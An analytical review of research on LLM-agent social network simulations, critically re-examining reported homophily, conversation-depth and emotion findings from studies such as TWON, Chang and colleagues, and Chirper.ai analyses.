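Half the chains involved a single agent, which in this dataset means that everybody in the chain belonged to the same group. Five people comparing their symptoms of long COVID would count as one agent. In an LLM simulation, the same finding would be alarming, because it would mean that agents were talking to themselves.

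An LLM version of these agents may exist. *TWON social media*, a 2026 description of an experimental platform from the same EU-funded project, mentions simulations with 54 agents, also the total in the Reddit dataset. If these agents are the same groups turned into LLM agents, someone would have to read the new conversations separately and compare them with the old ones.

### Findings that the design favours

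Even though people wrote the text, the patterns may be weaker than they look. This is clearest for homophily, because the researchers grouped users by what they wrote and then found that users who talked to each other wrote similar things.

Grouping users by their words can make homophily look extreme even when they choose whom to reply to at random. In an invented forum, 100 users each write a post about masks and 100 others each write one about diet. Another 200 users each pick a post at random and leave one comment. Nine in ten comments stick to the subject of the post, and the rest change to the other subject. A researcher who then groups all 400 users by their words will put 90% of the commenters in the same group as the user they replied to. Chance would give 50%, so Newman's assortativity coefficient is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.8.

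Reading the threads would not expose the error. A reader would see users in the mask group talking to each other in similar language, because comments about masks mention masks. An automatic comparison of the users' keywords would give the same result. The two checks are not independent, because both use the comments that determined the users' groups.

The remedy is to group users by what they wrote earlier, in other threads. On the invented forum, those earlier comments would be as random as the later ones, so the share of comments within groups would fall to about 50% and the coefficient to 0. On Reddit the coefficient would probably stay above 0, because people seek out subjects that interest them, but the reading doesn't show how far.

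The dataset's network measures support the homophily finding less than the researchers suggest. They looked for communities of agents and calculated modularity, the share of ties inside communities minus the share expected at random. It was 0.083 for climate, 0.122 for COVID and 0.258 for technology. These values are low, especially because the method searches for the division with the highest modularity and so finds a positive value even in random networks. A separate measure of filter bubbles was at or near zero in all three domains. One reason for these low results may be that the networks leave out conversation within a single agent. The climate network has 35 ties, and its reported density of 0.192 is 35 divided by 14 × 13, the number of possible ties between different agents. If half the chains involve only one agent, the network omits much of the like-with-like conversation.

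Other findings are even closer to being true by definition. The researchers saw some sign that agents who comment on another agent's post often end up following that agent, but they had defined following as repeated commenting. They found little change of topic within chains, but they had linked only messages with similar topics. They had also picked the longest chains, so in many of them two agents were bound to keep interacting after their first exchange.

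Choosing the longest chains also affects the emotional findings. Longer conversations tend to be more toxic, so the sample probably contains more heated arguments than Reddit as a whole. Within a chain, the rise from a neutral start could reflect only the usual gap between posts and comments, or calm people leaving. The same-speaker test would not help here, because each agent in this dataset represents many people. If LongCovid is neutral in the second message and angry in the sixth, two different people may have written them. Reddit records who wrote each comment, so the researchers could run the test on the original threads.

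The figure of six or seven comments describes the longest chains, so it is too high for a typical Reddit conversation. It may be too low for the longest conversations, because the researchers had cut COVID threads at ten comments and then removed most of what remained. Removing an occasional user's comment from the middle of a long exchange would split the exchange or make it look shorter. Truncation could also produce the early burst of replies. In a thread with 200 comments over three days, the first ten might arrive within the hour, and a truncated copy would show a burst followed by silence. The researchers suspect that their grouping of users limited the depth of conversation.

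### What the reading and the labels can prove

The researchers say that human annotators read the chains, but not how many annotators there were, how often two of them agreed, or what proportion of the chains showed each pattern. They report no blinding, so the annotators presumably knew that the agents were the project's own. They also report no null model, such as chains assembled from arbitrary comments. Some of the questions are also leading. Asking why two agents interact more often after a specific interaction assumes that they do. Asking whether sentiment follows "known behavioral dynamics" encourages annotators to look for the rising anger that most people already expect.

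Without figures, "mostly confirms" is hard to interpret. Suppose readers find rising emotion in 80% of chains and a sentiment program independently detects it in 80%. They will both find a rise in 64% of chains and no rise in 4%, so they will agree on 68%. That would count as mostly confirming, even though the program's answers carry no information about the readers'. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. With 75% agreement, kappa would be (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22, which is weak.

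Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. The pipeline labels the emotions in each message and builds each agent's emotional profile from those labels. The researchers note that the emotions in a chain generally fit the typical profiles of its agents. If the program labels words like "fatigue" or "hospital" as fear, LongCovid will have a fearful profile and its conversations will be fearful too, even if the patients weren't afraid.

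The method still has several strengths. A reader can quickly notice problems that automatic measures miss, such as a reply that makes no sense or an argument in which neither side has understood the other. Reading long chains is reasonable because a single comment cannot show escalation. Groups of real users are also better evidence of what people are like than personas invented by a modeller. The follow rule is simple enough for anyone to check, and it ignores people who met only once. The researchers report that the differences between the three domains persisted when they varied the rule's thresholds, and warn that the inferred follows are proxies for sustained attention.

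The dataset's figures for particular communities could also allow stricter tests of simulated networks. Many of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed validated a simulated network by checking for general properties of social networks, such as homophily or a scale-free structure, in which a few accounts have most of the ties. In the climate network, for example, 10 of the 35 follows are returned, while in the COVID and technology networks none are, so a simulation of climate debate with no mutual ties would not match the human data. But a fair comparison would have to put the simulated agents through the same filters and grouping, because a follow between two crowds differs from a follow between two accounts.

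The manual reading tested how the data was processed. Linking messages by topic and merging thousands of users into 54 agents could easily have produced sequences that made no sense, and the readers found the sequences coherent. That is useful to know before building a simulation on the dataset, but it is a much smaller claim than the researchers' claim that the reading supports the dataset's realism in emotional and social behaviour.

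### LLM agents judged by automatic labels

The same institute has also built simulations in which language models do write the messages. *Agent-Based Simulations of Online Political Discussions* (Sittar, Guček and Grobelnik, 2025) simulated German political Twitter with 51 agents over 30 rounds. It used two fine-tuned (further trained) copies of a small Llama model, one to write posts like those of members of the German parliament and one to write replies like those of ordinary users. In each round, a fifth of the agents posted and the rest commented. All agents were politically neutral, so the simulation could not show political homophily.

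Sittar and colleagues used classifiers to check their agents' output for sentiment, irony, offensiveness and hate speech, and found little hostility. They did not report the same scores for the human tweets, so we can't tell whether the agents were as civil as German Twitter users or far more civil. They conclude that politicians with higher positive scores are "generally more liked", although they say they ran the analysis on generated data. Such data can show which politicians the model writes about warmly, but not how the public feels about them.

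They report as their main result on conversation that agents were more active when they had a record of earlier discussions. Runs with a record and no limits on the agents' time or motivation produced 83 to 212 posts. The two runs without a record produced 77 and 80, but they also limited the agents' time and motivation. Nine other runs had both the limits and a record, and they produced only 50 to 71 posts. These nine runs also differed in how they ordered the feed, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the record had.

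Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested several ways of imitating users of X, formerly Twitter, in English and German, and concluded that researchers should measure a simulation's realism in the setting to which they fitted its components. Later in 2025, Sittar, Smiljanić and Guček took a similar approach in *Designing AI Agents for Social Media*. They trained a simulation on 88,330 items from Twitter conversations about artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency between April 2019 and April 2020, and compared its output with real conversations. They do not say whether they kept the conversations used for comparison out of the training data.

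The simulation has two agents, one for each subject, and a single fine-tuned model writes for both. A separate program, the scheduler, decides which agent acts next and when, whether it posts or replies, and the topic and emotional tone. The model then writes a message to fit. With two agents and one model there is no homophily to measure, but the study is relevant to conversation and emotion.

### A scheduler that never replies

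Sittar and colleagues compared a simple scheduler, which always picks the most probable option, with one that uses machine learning. Their table of results disagrees with the figures in their running text, which are supposed to describe the simple scheduler:

| | Simple scheduler (table) | Machine-learning scheduler (table) | Running text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the right agent | 44.8% | 55.2% | 61.3% |
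| Picks correctly between post and reply | 74.4% | 67.8% | 96.8% |
| Average error in timing | 5.41 minutes | 7.11 minutes | 50.7 minutes |
| Replies as a share of its choices | 0% | 35% | 5.5% |

In the real data, 73% of messages were posts and 27% were replies. The simple scheduler reached 74.4% accuracy by choosing "post" every time, so a simulation run on it would contain no conversation. It still beat the machine-learning scheduler, which scored 67.8%, because a scheduler can score well on accuracy by ignoring rare actions such as replies. The machine-learning scheduler is clearly the better model of people. It chose to reply 35% of the time, and if it had placed those replies at random, it would have been right about 57% of the time (0.65 × 0.73 + 0.35 × 0.27). Its higher score reflects some ability to tell when a reply is due.

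The figures for picking the right agent have the same weakness. The simple scheduler always chose the cryptocurrency agent and was right 44.8% of the time. The machine-learning scheduler was right 55.2% of the time, the same score it would have got by always choosing the other agent.

The timing results are also less impressive than they seem. Both schedulers in the table came within 15 minutes of the right time in more than 99% of cases, but 88,330 messages in a year is about one every six minutes. A scheduler that always predicted that the next message would come immediately would be wrong by about six minutes on average, half a minute worse than the simple scheduler but better than the machine-learning one.

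The 96.8% accuracy given in the text cannot refer to the same data as the table. If 27% of the real messages are replies and the scheduler predicts only 5.5%, it must have misclassified at least 21.5% of all messages as posts, so its accuracy could not exceed 78.5%. The researchers call a mix of 94.5% posts and 5.5% replies realistic, but the share of replies in the table is nearly five times as large. Perhaps the figures come from different versions of the system or different test data. The conclusion cites only the higher figures, so a reader who skipped the table would think that the scheduler almost always chose correctly between posting and replying.

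Neither set shows much about the depth of conversation. The scheduler directly determines the share of replies, and the researchers do not report how deep the simulated threads went or how often two speakers replied to each other in turn.

### Flatter than Twitter

Sittar and colleagues compared the emotional tone of real and simulated conversations by averaging classifier scores over samples of each. Both sets scored about 0.95 for "not hate" and 0.75 for "non-offensive". The simulated conversations scored lower than the Twitter ones on irony (0.04 against 0.12) and positive sentiment (0.49 against 0.62), but higher on neutral sentiment (0.78 against 0.71). The researchers conclude that their agents are emotionally flatter than people.

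It is unclear what the scores measure. The positive and neutral scores for real tweets add up to 1.33, so they cannot be shares of a single set of labels. They may be the classifier's average confidence in the messages to which it gave each label. In that case, a lower positive score would mean that the classifier was less confident about the simulated messages it labelled positive, not that it labelled fewer of them positive. The researchers give no error margins and do not say how many conversations they sampled.

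The flatness is still the most credible result in the study, because the design made it less likely. The researchers trained the model on tweets from these communities and the scheduler set its emotional tone, so a match would have been unsurprising and partly a test of whether the model followed instructions. The model still produced a third as much irony as the real users, according to a classifier that scored both in the same way. The classifier could have missed a kind of irony that the model tends to use, but it seems more likely that the model writes too literally.

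The close match on hate speech means less, because discussions of technology contain little hate and a model that never wrote a hostile word would score about as well. Averages over whole conversations also cannot reveal escalation or emotional contagion, since shuffling the messages within every thread would leave all of these scores unchanged. Sittar and colleagues set out to compare emotional trends over time, which would have required a score for each turn in both the real and the simulated conversations.

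They also compared the meaning of the generated messages with that of real ones and found an average cosine similarity of 0.40, which they call moderate alignment. They give no baseline, and arbitrary pairs of texts on Moltbook typically scored higher. The Moltbook study may have used a different embedding model, but any two texts about cryptocurrency could easily score 0.40.

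## Language models choosing whom to befriend or follow

The Ljubljana simulations of Twitter could not test political homophily, but other researchers have tested it directly by letting language models decide who connects with whom. In the simplest experiments, the model picks friends from a list of short profiles, and no one posts anything.

### Friends picked from a list of profiles

Chang and colleagues drew 50 personas from US population statistics, each with a gender, age, race or ethnicity, religion and party (Democrat or Republican). They had models build friendship networks among the personas in three ways. With the global method, the model received all 50 profiles in one prompt and returned a list of pairs. With the local method, it played one persona at a time and picked friends from the other 49, and a tie existed if either persona picked the other. The sequential method added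 information about the friendships formed so far to the local method's prompt.

The researchers generated 30 networks per method with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and compared them with eight real friendship networks, including some among physicians, students and prisoners. The measures included the share of possible ties that existed, how often a person's friends knew each other, and how unevenly friends were distributed. The global networks were much too sparse and fragmented, while the local and sequential ones resembled the real networks. The researchers measured the difference between generated and real networks with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Averaged over the measures, it was 0.33 for the sequential method, 0.36 for the local method and 0.89 for the global method. The best of three standard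 mathematical network models, with settings fitted to the real networks, scored 0.50.

This is a good result for a language model that had seen none of the real networks, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best of six models. The other five created far too many ties, and Chang and colleagues reduced the number by telling the models how many friends to pick. The eight real networks also lacked data on their members' politics or religion, so the researchers took their figures for human homophily from other studies.

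For politics, they used Halberstam and Knight's 2016 study of Twitter. Cross-party ties there were 0.528 times as common as chance would produce, and same-party ties were 1.404 times as common. These two ratios are enough to work out how many ties crossed party lines. If chance would make a share x of ties cross-party, then 0.528x + 1.404(1 − x) = 1, so x is 46%, and the observed share is 0.528 × 46% = 24%. The same calculation works for the simulated networks:

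| Network | Cross-party ties relative to chance | Share of all ties |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 0.53 | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, sequential | 0.34 | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, local | 0.18 | 9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, sequential | about 0 | about 0% |

GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B often produced separate networks for Democrats and Republicans, with no ties between them. The gap between simulated and human networks may be larger than the table suggests, because Halberstam and Knight studied people who followed politicians, and such people may be more likely than others to follow like-minded accounts.

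The simulated networks had less homophily by race and religion than real ones. In the sequential networks, ties between people of different races or ethnicities were 0.80 times as common as expected by chance, and ties between people of different religions were 0.81 times as common. The corresponding ratios were 0.25 and 0.44 among Americans' confidants in 2004, and 0.44 and 0.69 among friends on the social network MySpace. Chang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have discouraged the models from using race and religion.

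The experiment's design probably explains part of the shortfall too. People meet through neighbourhoods, schools and workplaces that are already sorted by race and religion, which is the induced homophily that Kossinets and Watts described. In these prompts every persona could pick any other, so even a model that chose exactly as people do would produce less racial homophily than a real network has. By the same reasoning, the excess political homophily is more striking than it looks in the table, because the models produced it without surroundings that were already sorted by party.

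### How the prompt changes which trait matters

Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, adapted this code to test how much the results depend on the prompt. They produced 192 networks among 50 fixed personas, using three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is well behind the strongest models of 2026. They varied the prompting method, the prompt's language and the country it named. Their personas include the same numbers of Republicans, Democrats, Protestants and unreligious people as those of Chang and colleagues, so the two studies may share a population. If they do, the second is not a fully independent check.

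Party was usually the strongest influence on ties under the sequential and local methods, and under a new iterative method in which the model revised the network over three rounds. Under the global method, age was usually the strongest. Same-age ties were 1.82 times as common as expected by chance, and same-party ties 1.61 times. Kilaru and colleagues suggest that a model reading 50 profiles at once relies on details that are easy to compare, such as age.

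But whether age overtook party depends on the measure. With 26 Republicans and 24 Democrats, 49% of random ties would join members of the same party, so a ratio of 1.61 means that 79% of ties did. Correcting for chance as Newman's coefficient does gives (0.79 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.59 for party. If the researchers grouped ages into the three bands that Chang and colleagues used, 32% of random ties would join people in the same band, and a ratio of 1.82 would mean that 59% of ties did. The same correction then gives 0.40 for age. The global method did weaken sorting by party, but party may still have been the stronger influence. Kilaru and colleagues warn that the ratios for different traits are not directly comparable.

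The language of the prompt affected homophily even when the personas and the country stayed the same. Religious homophily rose sharply in Hindi, where same-religion ties reached 1.74 times the chance level under the global method. Same-party ties stayed between 1.57 and 1.79 times the chance level across all languages and methods, so 12% to 23% of ties crossed party lines. The 23% figure is close to Twitter's 24%, so not every model and prompt greatly exaggerates political sorting.

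Kilaru and colleagues attribute the effect of Hindi to the importance of religion in Hindi-language text, but they did not test this. They also made only two networks for each combination of settings, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They used one American roster throughout, so the people in their simulated Japan were Republicans and Democrats.

### Sorting by favourite colour

Language-model agents also tend to form ties with similar agents when politics plays no part. Papachristou and Yuan (2025), in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, gave each of 50 agents a random hobby, home town or region, and favourite colour, and let each form up to five ties. All the models tested produced homophily on all three traits, and favourite colour mattered about as much as hobbies. Homophily on a lucky number between 0 and 9 was much weaker, though still above chance.

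Papachristou and Yuan compare the agents' preference for similar others with psychology experiments in which people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. A simpler explanation is that the agents had little other information. Someone who has to choose five friends from profiles listing hobbies, places and colours will probably choose people who match on something. On a real platform, few users know a stranger's favourite colour, and they have many other reasons to follow someone.

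The researchers also used real networks, including Facebook friendships at three American universities and calls and texts within a company. They removed one of a person's ties, showed the model a set of candidates that included the lost contact, and asked it to choose in that person's place. Papachristou and Yuan then modelled the probability of choosing a candidate as proportional to

d^a × w^h × c^t

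where d is the candidate's number of ties, w is a score for shared attributes and c is a score for mutual friends. The exponents a, h and t measure how strongly each factor affects the choice. For Caltech's Facebook network, h was 0.65 with GPT-3.5 and 2.13 with GPT-4o Mini. Doubling the score for shared attributes therefore multiplied a candidate's odds by 1.6 with the older model and by 4.4 with the newer one. Newer models do not always sort more strongly, since h was 0.55 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

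In the company network, the homophily measure h was negative for all five models, meaning that agents tended to choose people of a different rank. Rank, either manager or subordinate, was the only attribute employees had. Papachristou and Yuan interpret this as subordinates seeking out managers to advance their careers. The models therefore do not favor similar people in every setting.

These exponents describe the models' choices and don't by themselves show that people would choose the same way. The researchers also ran a survey and report strong alignment between human and model decisions. This supports using models to predict how people answer questions about whom they would befriend. It is weaker evidence about real friendships, which usually start with a meeting rather than a list of candidates.

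### Ties chosen from posts

In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues simulated how people on a social platform decide whom to follow after reading what others write. They used networks of about 1,000 active users, built from real posts and interactions. At each step, one agent reads part of its feed and writes a post based on its user's earlier posts. With probability p, it also drops one account it follows and then follows one of five candidates. In the basic version, the simulator picks these candidates at random. The agents judge each other by their recent posts, not by a stated party or opinion.

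The researchers ran the simulation with five language models and compared the results with real networks. They also ran a version in which simple equations replaced the models, so that agents moved towards their neighbours' opinions and followed the most similar candidates. In another version, all changes were random. The table gives the average error in the assortativity coefficient for opinion:

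| Real network | Random changes | Equations | Five language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about COVID-19 vaccination | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.029 to 0.033 |
| Tweets about the war in Ukraine | 0.191 | 0.091 | 0.077 to 0.084 |
| Bluesky posts about the 2024 US election | 0.101 | 0.002 | 0.006 to 0.013 |

Language models can come close to the human level of homophily, but simple equations sometimes come closer. The models did clearly better than the equations on vaccination and slightly better on Ukraine, but worse on Bluesky.

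The agents also began with ties between real users, which gave them a head start in matching the real networks. The best-fitting values of p were 0.03 for Bluesky, 0.2 for vaccination and 0.5 for Ukraine. With one agent acting at each of 2,000 steps, these values produce about 60, 400 and 1,000 tie changes, so the Bluesky agents would have replaced very few of their initial ties. The researchers identified the best values by comparing simulations with the real networks, so a good fit at those values is partly due to calibration.

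The models simulated opinions less accurately than ties. Among users who changed their stance, the models predicted the new stance correctly 34% to 46% of the time, compared with 33% for random changes.

Gu and colleagues also gave the five models identical prompts and compared their decisions. Any two models dropped the same account 58% to 74% of the time and followed the same new account about half the time. Picking at random from five candidates would produce agreement 20% of the time, so the models agreed well above chance, but switching to another model would still have changed about half of the new follows.

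An earlier trial without real posts showed how the opinions a model tends to express can affect sorting. Agents cannot sort themselves by opinion if the model writes only one side of the argument. The researchers assigned each agent a position on COVID-19 vaccines and asked the model to write posts to match. Google's Gemini often wrote neutral or supportive posts when instructed to write opposing ones. Its agents tended towards agreement, while ChatGPT's split into opposing camps.

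Agents with explicit political personas sorted themselves far more strongly in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), which simulated a platform with only posting, reposting and following. Larooij and Törnberg based 500 personas on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and had a language model expand each into a biography. GPT-4o Mini made the agents' choices over 10,000 steps.

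Larooij and Törnberg measured homophily with the E–I index, the number of ties between groups minus the number within groups, divided by the total. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so 92% of ties were within groups. The index does not correct for chance, but chance alone would put only about half of ties within groups if there were two parties of similar size, and fewer if some people belonged to neither. The researchers aimed to reproduce general patterns, not to match human figures, so the index shows that the agents sorted themselves but not whether they did so realistically.

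### How much the feed contributes

If a feed mostly contains posts from one party, agents can end up following that party without preferring it. In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) ruled this out by showing each new agent a random sample of 50 members. The agent saw each member's number of connections and one trait, such as gender or political orientation (liberal or conservative), and chose three to connect with. The networks grew to 350 members, and the researchers repeated each simulation 30 times with four models.

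Political orientation produced the strongest homophily, and gender and education the weakest. With GPT-4o Mini, the assortativity coefficient was close to 1 for almost every trait even though the samples were random, so the models' choices were enough to produce nearly complete separation. However, the prompt gave the agents only popularity and a single trait to choose by. Chang and colleagues found that homophily on a trait increased when it was the only one in the prompt, so these results probably exaggerate how strongly the models would sort people with fuller profiles.

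Larooij and Törnberg changed the feed while keeping the personas. Each agent's timeline had ten posts, half from accounts it followed and half popular posts from accounts it did not follow. Replacing the popular posts with the newest ones, or favouring posts from the opposing party, had little effect on homophily. The most effective change was to favour posts that a classifier rated as reasoned or empathetic, which moved the E–I index from −0.84 to −0.74 but still left 87% of ties within groups.

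Larooij and Törnberg conclude that echo chambers can form without recommendation algorithms, but their original platform had a simple one that selected popular posts from strangers. A feed of only random posts would have been a better test.

The feed made a larger difference in an earlier experiment by Ferraro, Galli and colleagues, *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations* (2024). They modelled 100 agents on Twitter users from the 2020 US election, 73 Republicans and 27 Democrats. A small open model extracted each user's personality and interests from their tweets. Over ten rounds, the agents could write a post, reshare someone else's or do nothing. The feed showed them either posts matching their interests or random posts.

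With matching posts, resharing made up 51% of the agents' actions, and the network of reshares showed statistically significant political homophily. With random posts, resharing fell to about 8%, and none of the three runs showed significant homophily. This suggests that the feed caused most of the homophily. But 8% of 1,000 actions is only about 80 reshares, so the share of cross-party reshares has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and runs of that size could easily miss moderate homophily. Ferraro and colleagues also did only one run with matching posts.

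They do not report how many of the matching posts came from an agent's own party. If 80% did, and 80% of reshares also went to the agent's own party, the agents would have shown no political preference. If only 60% did, with the same 80% of reshares, the agents' choices would have added to the effect of the feed.

Together, these studies suggest that the feed matters less when agents can easily tell which side someone is on. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's political runs, agents saw whether each candidate was liberal or conservative and separated without help from the feed, whereas Ferraro's agents saw only posts. The experiments also used different models and kinds of ties, so the visible label is only one possible reason for the difference.

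### Why party labels lead to stereotyped choices

A persona such as "woman, Asian, 58, Catholic, Democrat" leaves out most of what brings friends together, including where they met and what they find funny, so the model has to rely on what its training text associates with those few words. Chang and colleagues suspect that the amount of political conflict in online text causes the excess sorting. This is plausible, since people write far more about quarrels between Democrats and Republicans than about friendships in which politics never comes up. The party label also helps define the persona the model is playing, so choosing a friend from the other party may seem out of character.

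When Chang and colleagues asked the model to explain its choices, political party appeared in 87% of its explanations and religion, the next most common trait, in 43%. Such explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but these agree with the results of tests in which the researchers shuffled the traits or showed only some of them. Telling the model to pay attention to all demographics made little difference.

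The researchers had the model write a short list of interests for each persona, then built networks from the interests alone, without the label. Homophily fell for every trait but remained strongest for party. The interests still indicated party because the model had been given each persona's party when it wrote them. In a larger sample of 1,000 personas, "social justice" appeared among the interests of 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans.

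Larooij and Törnberg's platform had a similar problem. In one variant they hid the biographies of the accounts that agents were considering following, and homophily barely changed. Agents could still read the posts, which came from a model that had been told each author's politics, so hiding the biographies did not remove the political label's effect on the posts.

Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from real users' posts. These posts also reveal people's politics, but without the exaggeration a model may add when it writes from a label. The simulation came close to the human level of homophily, but the agents did not have to build a network from nothing, so the result does not show how strongly they would sort themselves if they did.

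## Homophily on Chirper.ai, a network populated only by chatbots

The experiments described so far had about 1,000 agents at most, and researchers controlled the conditions. Chirper.ai is a public website, similar to X, where tens of thousands of LLM agents have posted and followed one another for over a year. The agents started with no ties, so researchers can observe whether they connect with similar agents as the network forms. However, researchers cannot change anything on the platform and know only part of how it works.

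### How an agent spends its turn

Anyone could create an agent on Chirper.ai by writing a short description of a character, called a backstory, but could then only watch the agent. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) counted more than 45,000 accounts within a few months of the site's launch in April 2023.

*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent's turn worked in the first month. The platform gave the language model the agent's backstory and most relevant memories, and the model chose what to look at, such as trending posts or posts matching a search word. The agent then received a feed of 20 posts drawn at random from a pool of up to 50. The pool held up to ten posts each from the agent's search, posts that mentioned it and accounts it followed, plus ten popular posts and ten random ones. The agent picked one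 to three of the posts in its feed. For each, it could like or dislike the post, follow or unfollow the author, or mention the author in a new post.

Several language models ran the agents. *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) reports that Nous-Capybara, an open model, wrote 48% of the content and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 35%. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) reports that the platform moved from OpenAI's models to open ones around July 2023. It also states that the platform mainly used Claude 3.7 during the study, which cannot be right, because Anthropic released that model ten months after the study's data end.

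The broadest study of homophily on Chirper.ai, by Hashemi and Macy, covers 7 million English posts by 32,000 active agents between April 2023 and May 2024, along with the time of each follow. It compares the agents with people using figures from published studies of human networks. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) instead compares 7.7 million posts from Chirper.ai with 16 million posts by 117,000 users of Mastodon, a human network. Running the same homophily code on both collections would be a better test than relying on published figures.

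### What likes and dislikes can show

He and colleagues studied the first 28 days, with 33,299 agents, and counted every follow, like, dislike or mention as a tie. Agents strongly tended to form ties with others posting in the same language. On day 28 the assortativity coefficient was 0.67 between agents posting in English and Chinese, and 0.92 between those posting in Chinese and Japanese.

Sorting by subject among the 17,746 English-language agents was much weaker. Agents' posts were closer to the average of their own community than to the average of all English-language agents, but only by 0.18 to 0.33 standard deviations. Pairs that interacted more often also wrote more similar posts, with a correlation of 0.024 at most. That correlation is a poor guide to the strength of homophily because nearly all of the about 157 million possible pairs never interacted, so it would be tiny even if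 agents clearly preferred similar ones. He co-founded a company that simulates consumers with groups of chatbots, so he has a commercial interest in the result.

Hashemi and Macy object that counting likes, dislikes and comments as ties builds in a bias towards homophily. The feed could cause this bias. Suppose half the agents write about cats and half about finance, and a new cat agent searches for "cats". It has no follows or mentions yet, so its pool holds ten search results, ten popular posts and ten random ones. All the search results and half of the other posts are about cats, so two thirds of its feed will be about cats. If every agent searches for its own subject and then reacts to posts at random, 67% of ties will join agents with the same subject, against 50% by chance. Newman's coefficient would be 0.33, although no agent prefers similar authors. Counting dislikes also makes two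 agents that dislike each other's posts look as close as two that like each other's posts.

Hashemi and Macy count only follows, which avoids the problem with dislikes but not the one with the feed. Agents followed accounts whose posts they saw in the feed, so a feed full of cat posts would also lead cat agents to follow each other.

### Two ratios of similarity

Hashemi and Macy represented each agent by the average embedding of its posts and used an algorithm to divide the follow network into communities. An agent's average cosine similarity with members of its own community was 1.22 times its similarity with 100 random agents from outside. They do not report the cosines themselves, so the ratio is hard to interpret. It could come from 0.61 and 0.50, a noticeable difference, or from 0.12 and 0.10, a tiny one.

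Members of a community could have become alike after following one another, so Hashemi and Macy compared agents, month by month, with the accounts they followed. In every month, agents were more similar to these accounts than to those they did not follow, by a factor of 1.91 on average. The main text describes agents as 1.91 times more likely to follow similar ones, but the appendix defines the figure as a ratio of average similarities. For example, an agent with an average cosine similarity of 0.42 to accounts it follows and 0.22 to other accounts would have a ratio of 1.91. This ratio does not show how much similarity raises the chance of a follow.

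A few unusual agents can also raise the average ratio. An agent with a cosine similarity of 0.30 to accounts it follows and 0.05 to others contributes a ratio of 6.

The larger problem is that the appendix does not limit the comparison to posts written before the follow, and its definition of followed accounts could include some that an agent had followed for months. The ratio of 1.91 may therefore partly reflect similarity that developed after the follow. It is still the study's best evidence that agents chose to follow similar accounts, because the ratio was above 1 in every month, including the earliest, when agents had little time to influence each other.

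### Do neighbours grow alike?

To look for influence, Hashemi and Macy measured how similar connected agents were after different lengths of time. Similarity rose about sixfold over a year. It also rose among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so backstories cannot fully explain the increase. Agents' posts moved away from their backstories over time, which Hashemi and Macy attribute to interaction with other agents.

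They describe the evidence as consistent with social influence and call their study descriptive, not causal. However, they do not compare connected agents with unconnected pairs, which may have grown more alike too, for several reasons:

- Agents' average embeddings look more alike as they write more posts.
- An AI-text detector identified posts on the site more confidently as the year went on, which suggests that the style of the whole platform changed.
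- The platform replaced its language models in the middle of the year, which could have changed the style of thousands of agents at once.

The size of the rise is also puzzling. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so a sixfold rise means that newly connected agents had an average similarity of at most 0.17, which is low for agents that supposedly followed one another because they were already alike.

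Influence also requires agents to see their neighbours' posts. Coppolillo and colleagues could not observe what agents saw, so they assumed that each agent saw everything posted by the accounts it followed. Exposure estimated this way had no meaningful correlation with what the agents liked or commented on. The follow network may therefore be a poor guide to who reads whom, which weakens any claim that agents grew alike by reading the accounts they followed.

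Hashemi and Macy also trained a model to predict agents' politics. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 64 when it used only the backstory and 69 when it also used neighbours' posts and opinions. This shows that neighbours resemble each other in ways that backstories don't capture. Agents may choose similar neighbours or neighbours may influence each other, and this test can't distinguish the two.

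### Gendered language and a change of models

Fadaei and colleagues tried to measure choice and influence separately. They had data on 74,889 agents and analysed the 20,080 that posted mainly in English and had written at least 100 posts. They used GPT-4o Mini to score the language of each agent's posts each week from 0 (masculine) to 100 (feminine). An agent's score often moved back and forth from week to week, but in every week agents tended to follow others with similar scores. For each week, the researchers also built 100 random networks that preserved each agent's number of follows and followers. In these networks, the correlation between connected agents' scores was close to 0.

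It is less clear that the agents chose whom to follow by gender. On a test with 1,000 human Twitter users, the scores identified gender correctly 84% of the time, but they also depend heavily on what the posts are about. One agent scored 20 for a week of posts about extreme sports and a technology company. The model's explanations for other low scores mention archaeology, adventure and competition. Agents that followed others because they shared hobbies would therefore tend to score similarly to the accounts they followed.

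Fadaei and colleagues measured choice by estimating how a difference in scores affected the odds of a new follow. In the first eight weeks, each additional standard deviation of difference lowered the odds by 17.5%. In weeks 9 to 16 there was no clear effect, and in weeks 17 to 32 agents were slightly more likely to follow others with different scores. The preference for similar scores returned towards the end of the year. Homophily across the whole network persisted partly because the data contain no unfollows, so early ties stayed.

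The change of language models fell within weeks 9 to 16, which ran from late June to late August 2023. The researchers think similarity mattered less as the network filled up. A different model making different choices would also explain the decline, and the data cannot distinguish the two explanations. The researchers also estimated preferences as if each agent could have followed any other active agent, but the platform offered each one only a small set of candidates. The measured preference therefore combines the agent's choice with the platform's.

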